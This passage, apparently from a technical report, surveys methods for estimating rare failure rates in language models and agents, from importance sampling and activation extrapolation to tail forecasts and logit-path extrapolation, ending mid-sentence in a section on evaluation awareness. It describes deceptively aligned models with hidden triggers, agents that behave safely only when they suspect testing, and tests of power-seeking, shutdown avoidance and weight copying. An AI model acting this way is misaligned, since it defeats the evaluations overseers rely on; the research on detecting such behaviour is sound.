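*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) turned the problem into one that researchers could score. It used three small transformers with one, two and four layers. Each model takes 21 to 34 tokens as input and outputs the token with the highest logit (score), so only the input is random. The paper replaces the harmful event with a harmless one, the output of a particular token.

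The tests used eight input distributions, including hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code and random English words. Each drew its tokens independently, so the probability of any input was easy to calculate. For each distribution, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion inputs through each model to find output tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then gave each estimation method roughly 65,536 runs, too few for direct sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

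Two of the methods apply importance sampling to inputs, sampling more of the inputs that make the target token likely. The simpler one, ITGIS, treats each position separately, using gradients to estimate how much each possible token would raise the target's logit and then sampling the helpful tokens more often. The other, MHIS, takes a random walk through complete inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high target logit. It can therefore find tokens that raise the logit only in combination, such as two identical tokens at the end of the input.

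Both methods must find an input that produces the target, so they fail when finding one is too hard. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives that hash's probability immediately. Their alternative, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's activations or logits, then calculates how often that distribution would produce the target.

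### From ordinary activations to an unseen event

The simplest version of activation extrapolation uses the target token's margin, which is its logit minus the highest logit. The model outputs the token when the margin reaches zero. Suppose the margin averages −10 over the sampled inputs, with a standard deviation of 2, so that zero is five standard deviations above the mean. If the margin follows a normal distribution, the probability of reaching zero is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, even though no sampled input came close to zero. Wu and Hilton's baseline, Gaussian Logit Difference, is a slightly adjusted form of this calculation.

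Their main extrapolation method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), makes a weaker assumption about the shape of the distribution. It uses the activation vector just before the model computes its logits, a list of 512 numbers. The final calculation is known exactly, so the method can check whether any vector, real or invented, would produce the target token. It works as follows:

1. Run n inputs and record their activation vectors.
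2. Rescale the vectors so that every direction has the same variance and different directions are uncorrelated.
3. Find the shortest vector from the centre of the data that would produce the target token, and use its direction.
4. Split each recorded vector into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, which gives n² artificial vectors, and calculate the share that would produce the target.

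With 65,536 inputs, this gives 4.3 billion combinations. Suppose the target appears only when a and b are both unusually high, and each is that high on one input in 10,000. If they are independent, the true probability is 10⁻⁸. The sample contains on average about 6.6 high values of each, but almost certainly no input where both are high. Combining every a with every b gives about 43 successes among the 4.3 billion artificial vectors, so the estimate is 10⁻⁸, which matches the true probability.

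But uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. If a high value of a made a high value of b 50 times more likely, the true probability would be 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the sample would still have a 97% chance of containing no success. The combined vectors would give an estimate 50 times too low. Even if the parts are independent, the method doesn't help when the event depends on only one of them.

Failures caused by a sharply defined trigger are even harder to estimate. Suppose the margin on ordinary inputs averages −20 with a standard deviation of 2, but one input in a million contains a trigger that pushes it above zero. A sample of 65,536 inputs has a 94% chance of missing the trigger, and a normal curve fitted to that sample would then put the probability of failure at about 10⁻²³ instead of 10⁻⁶. Extrapolation can detect a rare failure only if ordinary activations contain some sign of it, and a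 deceptively aligned model's activations may contain few.

The Alignment Research Center would therefore like to follow the distribution through the whole network. In the simplest version, a tester starts with a normal distribution over inputs, calculates the mean and covariance after each layer, and uses the final values to estimate the probability of the event. This estimate can be badly wrong when two layers repeat a calculation. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next computes it again and compares the answers. The answers always agree, but a method that treats them as independent coin tosses estimates a 50% chance of agreement.

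*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that following the distribution can work in a simpler setting, wide networks with random weights. The method passes cumulants, which describe a distribution's mean, spread and shape, through the layers. For events so rare that the samples would be expected to contain less than one, it was more accurate than all the sampling baselines, including two that extrapolated from samples. Direct sampling did worse than always estimating a probability of zero. But training gives language models much more complicated structure than these random networks have.

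### Why the score matters

Wu and Hilton scored relative rather than absolute errors, using the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate e, it is

p/e − ln(p/e) − 1.

This loss is zero when e = p and depends only on their ratio. It is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The loss is also a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting an honest estimate.

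An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and the importance-sampling methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with the formula ae^c + b, choosing a, b and c to minimise the loss. They fitted the formula on the other tokens when scoring each one. The average losses were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS (adjusts each position separately) | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
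| MHIS (random walk over inputs) | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| QLD (recombines activations) | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Importance sampling did best. The random walk's advantage over the simpler method appeared in the larger models, where tokens interact more. But even the random walk's loss of 1.48 is what a method would get if every estimate were about four times too low or 11 times too high. QLD's advantage over a constant guess was about 40% smaller in the four-layer model than in the one-layer model. Giving QLD many more samples helped only up to a point, which suggests that the independence assumption was the main problem.

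The adjustment has a serious drawback, because it requires the true probabilities of similar events. A developer estimating the rate of database deletion would not have them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the unadjusted estimates instead. Their loss for an estimate e is

∫ (from p to e) (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt,

which they multiply by p^(α−2) so that errors on rarer events count about equally. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets the relative cost of underestimates. With ε close to zero, being ten times too low costs the same as being ten times too high at α = 1.5, about five times as much at α = 2, and 100 times as much at α = 3. They suggest values of 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks.

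### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu also introduced an estimator called Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), which applies splitting to activation vectors instead of partial trajectories. The method fits a distribution to 65,536 ordinary activations, using Student t curves, which give extreme values more probability than normal curves do. Starting with 2,000 vectors, it repeatedly keeps the 40% with the highest target margins, copies them to restore the original number, and moves each copy through 900 small random steps. The steps follow the fitted distribution, but the method rejects any that would take the margin below the current cut-off.

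Each round multiplies the estimated probability by about 0.4, so reaching 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds. The method avoids QLD's assumption that one chosen direction is independent of everything else, but its standard version treats all the rescaled coordinates as independent when fitting the distribution.

The comparison used Wu and Hilton's models and input distributions, with a bug in the QLD code fixed. The table gives average losses for the one-, two- and four-layer models. Losses at different values of α are not comparable.

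| Method | α = 1.5 (equal penalties) | α = 2 (underestimates cost more) |
|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | 17 / 51 / 28 | 670 / 20,500 / 4,500 |
| QLD | 67 / 54 / 47 | 8 / 2,000 / 860 |
| MHIS | 456 / 453 / 380 | 312,000 / 285,000 / 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225 / 443 / 707 | 84,000 / 338,000 / 538,000 |

Importance sampling went from best to worst because its estimates of zero were not corrected, although the size of its loss depends heavily on ε. GA-AMLS did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally. QLD did best when underestimates were penalised more, because it tends to overestimate. Penalising underestimates more seems right for catastrophic actions, but a method that happens to overestimate on these small models might not do so elsewhere.

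The errors are still large. At α = 1.5, a loss of 28 is equivalent to every estimate being wrong by a factor of about 250, though a few huge errors probably account for much of the average. Across the settings that Parulekar and Liu tested repeatedly, the standard deviation of GA-AMLS's error between tokens ranged from a factor of five to more than 1,000. Repeated runs on the same token agreed closely, so a developer could not detect the error by repeating the estimate.

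Some of the worst errors come from the assumed shape of the distribution. In a test with 12 target tokens on hexadecimal strings, estimates were at least 1,000 times too low for 92% of tokens when the method assumed a normal distribution, 8% when it assumed the standard Student t curves, and none when it assumed a still heavier tail. The choice made much less difference on the other two input distributions in that test. A developer can't easily tell from ordinary activations which case applies.

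GA-AMLS also took about 300 to 400 times as long as QLD per estimate, and it may count activation vectors that no real input can produce. For probabilities around 10⁻⁹, even the reference values are rough because they are based on about four observed cases. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest cases, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD under equal penalties.

### RARETRAP: estimates from prompts and responses alone

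All these methods need access to the model's internals, which outside testers rarely have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduced RARETRAP, which needs only prompts and responses. It draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and converts them into a prompt of up to 40 tokens, using a small surrogate model's token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The conversion is fixed, so the random numbers define an exact distribution over prompts. Small changes to the numbers tend to produce related prompts.

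RARETRAP then applies splitting to the prompts. It sends 1,000 prompts to the target model, keeps the 100 with the most severe responses, and generates 900 new ones by making random changes to the numbers behind those 100. It accepts a new prompt only if its response is at least as severe as the current threshold. Each completed round multiplies the estimate by 0.1.

The tests estimated how often models produce responses of at least 20,000 tokens and how often they produce extremely repetitive ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the length thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then to 8,118. About a third of the final set reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or 3.35 × 10⁻⁴. This took 3,700 runs. Direct sampling with the same number of runs would have produced about one such response on average. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%.

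Across ten open-weight models, the estimates ranged from 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 1. In 16 of 40 tests, the behaviour was so common that the first 200 prompts were enough for an estimate. Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four settings, and in all four its average over five runs fell within the direct estimate's 95% interval. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities covered by that comparison, so the method remains untested at one in a million.

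Switching surrogates changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For Qwen3.8-27B, the probability of extreme repetition was 5.0% with one surrogate and 0.09% with another. Both can be correct because the surrogates give different prompt distributions. The prompts are also far from ordinary requests, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of those sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eshra and colleagues present the estimates as a way to compare models under a common distribution, and say the estimates do not measure how common the behaviour is in deployment.

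### Real agent tasks have no formula

The methods need different amounts of information about inputs. Importance sampling needs the probability of every input it draws, and RARETRAP needs a rule that turns random numbers into prompts. Activation extrapolation needs only a sample of inputs, as the Alignment Research Center points out, so a developer could in principle apply it to logged tasks. But the developer would then have to estimate the shape of the tail, which led to errors of several orders of magnitude in the experiments.

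For an agent, the input also includes files, web pages and tool results that arrive during the run, many of which depend on the agent's earlier actions. No developer has a formula for how often each combination occurs. Wu and Hilton suggest using a generative model to define the input distribution. A developer could train one on logged tasks, but the estimate would then depend on how well the model reproduced rare tasks. If a trigger occurs in one real task in a million but the model produces it once in a trillion, even an exact calculation gives a rate a million times too low.

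A wider distribution of inputs, such as ordinary tasks with random noise added, is more likely to include the trigger. The trigger's probability under that distribution isn't its rate in deployment, but it may still help distinguish a harmless model from a deceptive one. This method can also fail if the model can anticipate an input that the testers can't construct. The center gives the example of the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the model expects somebody to solve after release.

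A failure can also require both a rare input and a rare output. Yang and colleagues note that deployment risk may be an average over many inputs. If one task in 10,000 contains a trigger and the agent acts on it once in 1,000 runs of such a task, the overall rate is 10⁻⁷. Methods that study only outputs won't detect this failure unless someone supplies a task with the trigger. If a method for rare inputs assumes the model is deterministic, it doesn't account for the agent acting on the trigger in only some runs.

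For now, the most practical use is probably on a narrow family of tasks whose inputs a developer can describe. For example, a disk-cleaning task might vary in its file names, permissions and error messages, with frequencies taken from usage logs. The developer could then use splitting to search for dangerous combinations while tracking their probability. If the estimated failure probability were 10⁻⁵ and such tasks made up 1% of deployment, they would add 10⁻⁷ to the overall rate, provided the logs gave the right frequencies for the dangerous combinations.

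## Extrapolating to rates never observed

When failures are too rare for even an efficient test to measure, a developer can measure them where they are more common, fit a trend and extend it. The trend can run across tasks, from the riskiest of 1,000 tasks to the riskiest of 100,000, or across models, from a less safe version that fails often to the target model that rarely does. Either approach can greatly reduce the testing needed, but the estimate depends on the trend continuing beyond the observed data.

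### The three shapes of a tail

Extreme value theory mainly describes the largest of many random values. Averages of many values tend towards a normal distribution, and a similar law holds for maxima. If the maximum of n independent values, suitably rescaled, approaches a fixed distribution as n grows, that distribution has one of three shapes. It is Gumbel when the tail of the values falls off roughly exponentially, as it does for normal and log-normal values. It is Fréchet when the tail falls off more slowly, as a power of the value. It is Weibull when the values have a hard upper limit.

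In practice, statisticians usually look at all the values above a high threshold instead of only the maximum. Suppose a developer scores every trajectory by how close it came to disaster. For a threshold u, the theory says that the excess over u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(score > u + y, given score > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ gives a heavy Fréchet tail, a negative ξ gives a tail that ends at a fixed point, and at ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

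The shape parameter has the largest effect far from the data. Suppose 1% of trajectories exceed the threshold, σ is 1, and harm occurs ten units above the threshold.

| ξ | Share of trajectories one unit above the threshold | Share ten units above (harm) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.35% | 0 |
| −0.05 | 0.36% | 9.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0 | 0.37% | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.1 | 0.39% | 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.2 | 0.40% | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

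The five curves nearly coincide where there is plenty of data, but their estimates of the rate of harm differ by orders of magnitude. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ between two models with 80% power requires about 1,570 scores above the threshold from each model. With the threshold at the top 5%, that means over 31,000 prompts per model. In the table, a difference of 0.1 in ξ changes the estimated rate of harm about 22-fold, from 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.8 × 10⁻⁶.

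Zhou tried to compare the tails of toxicity scores from four open models and ran into several problems. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to 0.009, even though the pilot data had passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. The raw scores also seemed to have very heavy tails, which is impossible for a score that can't exceed 1. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, which have no upper limit, ξ was between −0.18 and 0. One pair of models still appeared to differ at one of five thresholds, but the difference failed a check against neighbouring thresholds.

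Choosing the threshold involves a trade-off that more data can ease but not remove. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that a low threshold leaves more scores to fit, but the formula may not yet describe them well. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) adds that extreme value theory removes the risk of choosing a wrong model only in the limit, and that convergence can be slow. The theory therefore can't establish whether the top 1% of a test set is far enough into the tail for the formula to apply.

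### From the worst of 1,000 queries to the worst of 100,000

Jones and colleagues applied this theory to language models. They start from each query's elicitation probability, which can be informative when a single response isn't. A query with an elicitation probability of 10⁻³ will usually pass a test but is much more likely to fail than one at 10⁻⁹.

For a query with elicitation probability p, they compute the score

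ψ = −log(−log p).

The score has no upper or lower limit, so an extended trend can never predict a probability above 1. They then assume that the scores have a Gumbel tail. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, this means that for high scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

which is a straight line with a negative slope a. They fit the line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the score that one query in n should exceed, which is −(log n + b)/a. Converting this back into a probability gives the forecast.

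For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. For simplicity, the line here passes through only these two points. Each tenfold drop in frequency then raises ψ by 0.29, which multiplies the logarithm of p by 3/4. The base-10 logarithm therefore goes from −4 to −3, then to −2.25 for one query in 10,000 and −1.69 for one in 100,000.

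| Share of queries | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.22 | 10⁻⁴ (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.93 | 10⁻³ (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.64 | 0.0056 |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.36 | 0.02 |
| 1 in a million | −1.07 | 0.054 |

The same line gives three measures of risk. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n deployed queries, which is about 0.02 for 100,000 queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some level. For a level of 0.1, it is about one in 7 million. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful response when the model answers each query once. Among 100,000 queries, the riskiest 1% would produce 0.54 harmful responses on average, so the aggregate risk is at least 42%, even though probably no single query has an elicitation probability much above 0.02.

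The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the measurements. If the value for one query in 1,000 had been 2 × 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻³, the forecast for one in 100,000 would have been 0.059. If it had been 5 × 10⁻⁴, the forecast would have been 0.0056, so a fourfold difference in one measured value changes the forecast about tenfold.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main tests, another model wrote 100,000 queries asking for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, Jones and colleagues fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of the queries and forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save compute, they mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model instead of thousands of samples.

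On average the forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a log-normal fit, which uses all the scores instead of the ten highest. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

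Increasing the test size from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the forecasts' average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude, but the log-normal fit's error by only 0.08. Jones and colleagues report that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. For aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal fit.

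In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 responses to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether they contained a key piece of the harmful instructions. The average forecast error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 when assuming that the highest probability seen in testing would also be the highest in deployment. The elicitation probabilities were much higher here, because 500 samples are too few to measure a probability of 10⁻⁶.

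The tests closest to agents used multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions. Another model wrote about 100,000 system prompts that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet an assistant in areas such as sales or medicine. The questions offered a choice between an acceptable action and one that sought power, avoided shutdown, or copied the model's weights or other important information elsewhere. A system prompt's elicitation probability was the chance that Claude would pick the misaligned action when given that prompt.

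For the highest such probability, the average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18, when no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned option the more likely one, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. When Jones and colleagues scored sets of ten questions together, the two methods did about equally well. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect its behaviour on open-ended prompts, and the gap is presumably wider for an agent that has to carry out the action over many steps.

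The published method also gives no uncertainty estimate with its forecasts, and it assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Its longest forecasts were for a deployment about 1,000 times larger than the test, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would require forecasting for one a million times larger.

Applying the method to agents would also require many runs. In the earlier example of 400 tasks with 50 clean runs each, every estimated elicitation probability is zero, so there is no line to fit. Measuring a probability of 10⁻⁴ to within 10% takes about a million runs per task. Importance sampling or splitting could reduce that number, and Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on queries that are unlikely to rank among the highest.

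Angell and colleagues later used importance sampling to get cheaper estimates, which cover any harmful response instead of one fixed sentence. They took a random 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst-query risk among the others. If F(τ) is the share of measured queries with a probability of at most τ, the chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

The predictions were reliable, but the test was easy because the deployment set was only about 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, and most of the original requests would have had rewordings in both. The formula also doesn't extrapolate. If no measured query exceeds τ, F(τ) is 1 and the formula predicts a zero chance for any number of new queries. Angell and colleagues note that they don't rely on the limiting shapes, so their result doesn't test the straight line.

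### Why the line can be too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates the forecast's error into several parts. One is noise from having only a few high scores. With ten high scores, this noise makes the forecast too high on average, which is consistent with Jones and colleagues underestimating the risk in only a third of cases. Another is error from curvature, which tends to make the forecast too low if the tail is heavier than exponential and too high if it is lighter.

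The most important catastrophic risk comes from kinds of task that are missing from the test set. Suppose one task in 10,000 belongs to a kind on which the agent is especially dangerous. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 100,000 tasks will contain about ten. When the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary tasks, and a line fitted to those scores describes only ordinary tasks. This happens even when the test and deployment tasks come from the same distribution.

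Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. They scored each prompt by the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because its error was large, a line fitted to 250 prompts underestimated the worst of 2,050 others by 1.8 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues generated their queries by giving another model a few fixed instructions, so those queries were probably more uniform than real traffic.

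To make forecasts more accurate, Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large deployment set, and train the model to bring its worst deployment scores closer to the forecast line. In a game where a model has to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made leaks far less likely.

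The training can make a model more predictable by making it worse. In a version without a safeguard against this, the forecast improved but the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The method also needs scores for a deployment-sized set of tasks during training. It seems most useful to a developer who will need many forecasts for similar tasks.

### Following a path from a less safe model

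The other kind of extrapolation keeps the task fixed and varies the model. Safety training typically makes a failure rarer, so an earlier or deliberately less safe version of the target model may fail often enough for the rate to be measured. Logit-path extrapolation builds a series of models between the less safe version and the target, measures the failure rate of those that fail often, and extends the trend to the target.

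Reichherzer and colleagues built on this idea in ALE, which they published in October 2026. Let N be the model after safety training and M the model before it. For each possible next token, let d be the logarithm of its probability under M minus the logarithm of its probability under N. The model at position α on the path gives each token a log-probability of

log p_M + αd − log Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Setting α = −1 gives the safety-trained model and α = 0 gives the original. Positive values push further in the unsafe direction, beyond any model that anyone has trained.

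Suppose the odds of an unsafe token against a safe one are 1 to 1,000 after safety training and 1 to 100 before it. Each increase of 1 in α multiplies the odds by ten, so they are 1 to 10 at α = 1 and even at α = 2. The log-odds between any two tokens are exactly linear in α, but the failure rate of a complete response combines many tokens and many possible responses, so its logarithm is not necessarily linear.

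In practice the curve was roughly straight over part of the path. For the Qwen3-8B model that compares secret tokens, Reichherzer and colleagues measured the failure rate at α = 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5, fitted a line and extended it down to α = −1. The extrapolated rates were within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct counts for both the original and the safety-trained model, and required about 87 times fewer samples. They attribute this accuracy partly to luck.

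### Getting the slope from a single batch

Fitting a line through several points means dividing the samples among several positions. ALE needs samples at only one position, because the sampled failures contain information about the slope.

The failure rate P(α) is the sum of the probabilities of all failing responses. The slope of its logarithm is therefore the average slope of the individual log-probabilities, weighted by the responses' probabilities. Suppose the model fails in 12% of samples and has only two failing responses. One has a probability of 8%, and its log-probability rises by 1.5 per unit of α. The other has a probability of 4%, and its log-probability rises by 2.1. The slope of log P(α) is then (8 × 1.5 + 4 × 2.1)/12, or 1.7.

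Nobody can list every failing response, but sampled failures appear in proportion to their probability, so the developer can average their slopes. To calculate the slope for each response, the developer takes each token's value of d, subtracts the average d at that position under the current model, and adds up the differences. The average uses the same token probabilities that generated the sample.

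If the measured rate at α* is P* and the slope is s, the estimate at a lower position β is

P* × e^(−s(α* − β)).

With P* = 12%, s = 1.7 and α* = 4.5, the estimate for the safety-trained model at −1 is 0.12 × e^(−9.35), or about 10⁻⁵. Because the extrapolation covers a distance of 5.5, an error of 0.1 in the slope s changes the estimate by a factor of 1.7.

The developer must also choose α*. At high values the failure rate approaches 100% and the curve flattens, which makes the slope unreliable. ALE finds a suitable value without labelling any failures. It measures how far the amplified model's responses have moved from the original's and looks for the last stretch where an approximate failure rate rises steadily. In an ablation, only 6 of 35 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct counts when responses were sampled one unit higher, compared with 29 when they were sampled two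 units lower.

Reichherzer and colleagues used ALE to estimate 41 failure rates for versions of Qwen3-8B, 29 of them on short code expressions and 12 on complete functions from five benchmark tasks. Each estimate used one batch of 1,024 labelled samples, and 37 of the 41 were within a factor of three of an independent direct count. The rarest failures had rates of a few in 100,000. They also compared ALE with a four-point fit on 32 short-expression targets from a wider set, using the same number of labels for both methods. The typical error was a factor of 1.35 for ALE and 2.11 for the four-point fit.

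### Extrapolating or reweighting the same failures

Since ALE records the probabilities of every sampled response, the developer can also apply importance sampling to the same batch. This second estimate depends on the amplified model producing the target model's failures, whereas extrapolation depends on the trend being straight.

On the short expressions, where failures take a single form, reweighting with a specially chosen proposal model was more accurate than ALE, with a typical error of a factor of 1.19 compared with 1.36, but it needed almost four times as many labels. The complete functions can fail in several forms, and their results depended on failure-form coverage, measured here as the share of the target's failing programs that also appeared in the amplified samples. The table shows the estimates for some of these functions divided by the direct count, so 1 is exact. Some tasks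 appear twice, with different training checkpoints as targets.

| Function | Direct rate | ALE | Same samples, reweighted | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting data, later checkpoint | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| Loading a file, checkpoint 8 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| Loading a file, checkpoint 9 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| Encrypting data, earlier checkpoint | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
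| Choosing a key size, later checkpoint | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.86 | 0.80 | 94% |
| Handling a search pattern, earlier checkpoint | 2.9 × 10⁻² | 1.16 | 1.02 | 99% |

In the first row, none of the target's failing programs appeared in the amplified batch, and reweighting gave an estimate 77 times too low. Its computed 95% interval ran from 0.8% to 2% of the direct count, so no one could have detected the error from the interval. ALE was off by only 31%. When coverage was high, reweighting was usually more accurate, and ALE tended to overestimate.

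ALE's success at zero coverage is hard to interpret. In the file-loading rows, every failure in the direct counts came from code that used the safe loading function but didn't catch an error that the benchmark expected it to handle. Amplification reverses the training that moved the model towards the safe function, so it presumably produces mostly failures of another kind. It isn't clear why the trend in one kind of failure should predict the rate of another. ALE's estimate was also close for one checkpoint but eight times too low for the next.

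ALE can also miss a kind of failure entirely. In the earlier example, an agent deletes a database by following a misleading instruction with probability 10⁻⁶ and by writing a faulty script with probability 9 × 10⁻⁶. If amplification makes only the first kind of deletion more likely, all the sampled deletions will come from following the instruction, and extending a straight trend will give an estimate of 10⁻⁶. The true curve levels off at 10⁻⁵, far below where the developer measured the slope. Reweighting the same samples would also give 10⁻⁶, so comparing the two estimates wouldn't reveal the error.

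ALE needs the token probabilities of two related models, and it has so far been tested only on one 8-billion-parameter model writing short pieces of code. An agent's trajectory is much longer, and nobody has shown that its failure rate follows a straight line along such a path. Reichherzer and colleagues added a rule that ALE gives no answer when more than half of the amplified samples fail. They added it after seeing a case where ALE would otherwise have overestimated two rates by factors of 11 and 71.

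### What would justify a straight line

Theory gives some support for both kinds of line. Many distributions have Gumbel tails, which look straight on the right scale if the data go far enough out. But Jones and colleagues expect this shape for elicitation probabilities by analogy with training, during which a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve. They suggest that searching through more queries resembles more training. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but doesn't show where the straight part begins.

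For ALE, curvature causes an error of at most a factor of e^(CΔ²/2) if the curve's second derivative never exceeds C in magnitude between the measured position and the target, a distance Δ away. At a distance of 5.5, that factor is 4.5 if C is 0.1 and about 94 if C is 0.3. The developer can estimate the curvature at the measured position, but the bound C has to hold all the way to the target, including where failures are too rare to observe.

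The method's track record is a better argument for extrapolating. Jones and colleagues made forecasts for thousands of queries they had held back. When they forecast from 1,000 test queries, the average error was about the same for 90,000 deployed queries as for 10,000. A developer can repeat this check by fitting the line to a small part of its logs and forecasting the rest. Defenders can also point out that a test of n queries with no failures only puts an upper bound of 3/n on the rate, which may be thousands of times too high to help with a decision, and that treating the rate as zero is a worse extrapolation.

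Checking an extrapolation at one scale can't detect a cause of failure that appears only at a larger scale. If no task in the test contains a rare trigger, the fitted line is the same as for an agent that the trigger doesn't affect. The extrapolation would also fail for an agent that misbehaves only when it is confident that nobody is testing it.

Jones and colleagues compare their method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison also illustrates the objection to their method, because in summer many lakes have a warm upper layer of nearly constant temperature with a sharp drop beneath it. A straight line would fit measurements from the upper layer very well but predict the wrong temperature at the bottom.

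Extrapolating along a straight line seems reasonable over one or two orders of magnitude, when the failures have a known cause and the developer has tested the forecast on held-back data of the same kind. It is much harder to defend for a catastrophic action that nobody has observed, because the cause may also be unknown. A high forecast is still useful as a reason to look for the dangerous tasks before release, but a low one is weaker evidence and can't serve as an upper confidence bound. Even multiplying every forecast by ten wouldn't produce such a bound, because 28% of the worst-query forecasts missed by more than a factor of ten, and the published figures don't show how many of those were too low.

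## Agents that behave differently when tested

Every method so far, from counting to extrapolation, uses the agent's behaviour in a test as a sample of its behaviour in deployment. That fails if the agent can recognise a test and acts differently when it does. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to tell a test from real use. A model may have learned to be more careful when a prompt looks like a test, without any plan to deceive anyone.

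### Clean results bound a product

Suppose an agent causes harm with probability q when it takes a situation for real, and never otherwise. Let u be the share of test trajectories that it takes for real. Each test trajectory then contains the harmful event with probability uq, so after n clean trajectories the rule of three gives

uq ≤ 3/n, so q ≤ 3/(un).

The table applies this to the 20,000 clean trajectories of the running example. The last column assumes the agent never mistakes deployment for a test.

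| u | Test trajectories taken for real | Upper bound on q | Events allowed in a month of a million trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 160 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 300 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 1.5 × 10⁻² | 15,000 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 15% | 150,000 |
| 0 | 0 | none | up to 1 million |

If the judge also misses some events, the developer must divide the bound again, by the judge's sensitivity. More data helps only if u is above zero. If the agent takes just 1% of trajectories for real (u = 0.01), the developer needs 2 million clean trajectories to learn as much as it would from 20,000 that the agent took for real.

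The clean result gives no information about u, because its probability depends only on the product uq. Suppose one agent mistakes every test for deployment and has q = 10⁻⁵, while another mistakes only one test in 10,000 for deployment and has q = 0.1. Both have an 82% chance of passing all 20,000 test trajectories, but in a month of deployment the first causes about ten events and the second about 100,000.

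Agents can also suspect a test during real work. If v is the share of deployment trajectories that the agent takes for real, the deployment rate is vq and the bound on it is

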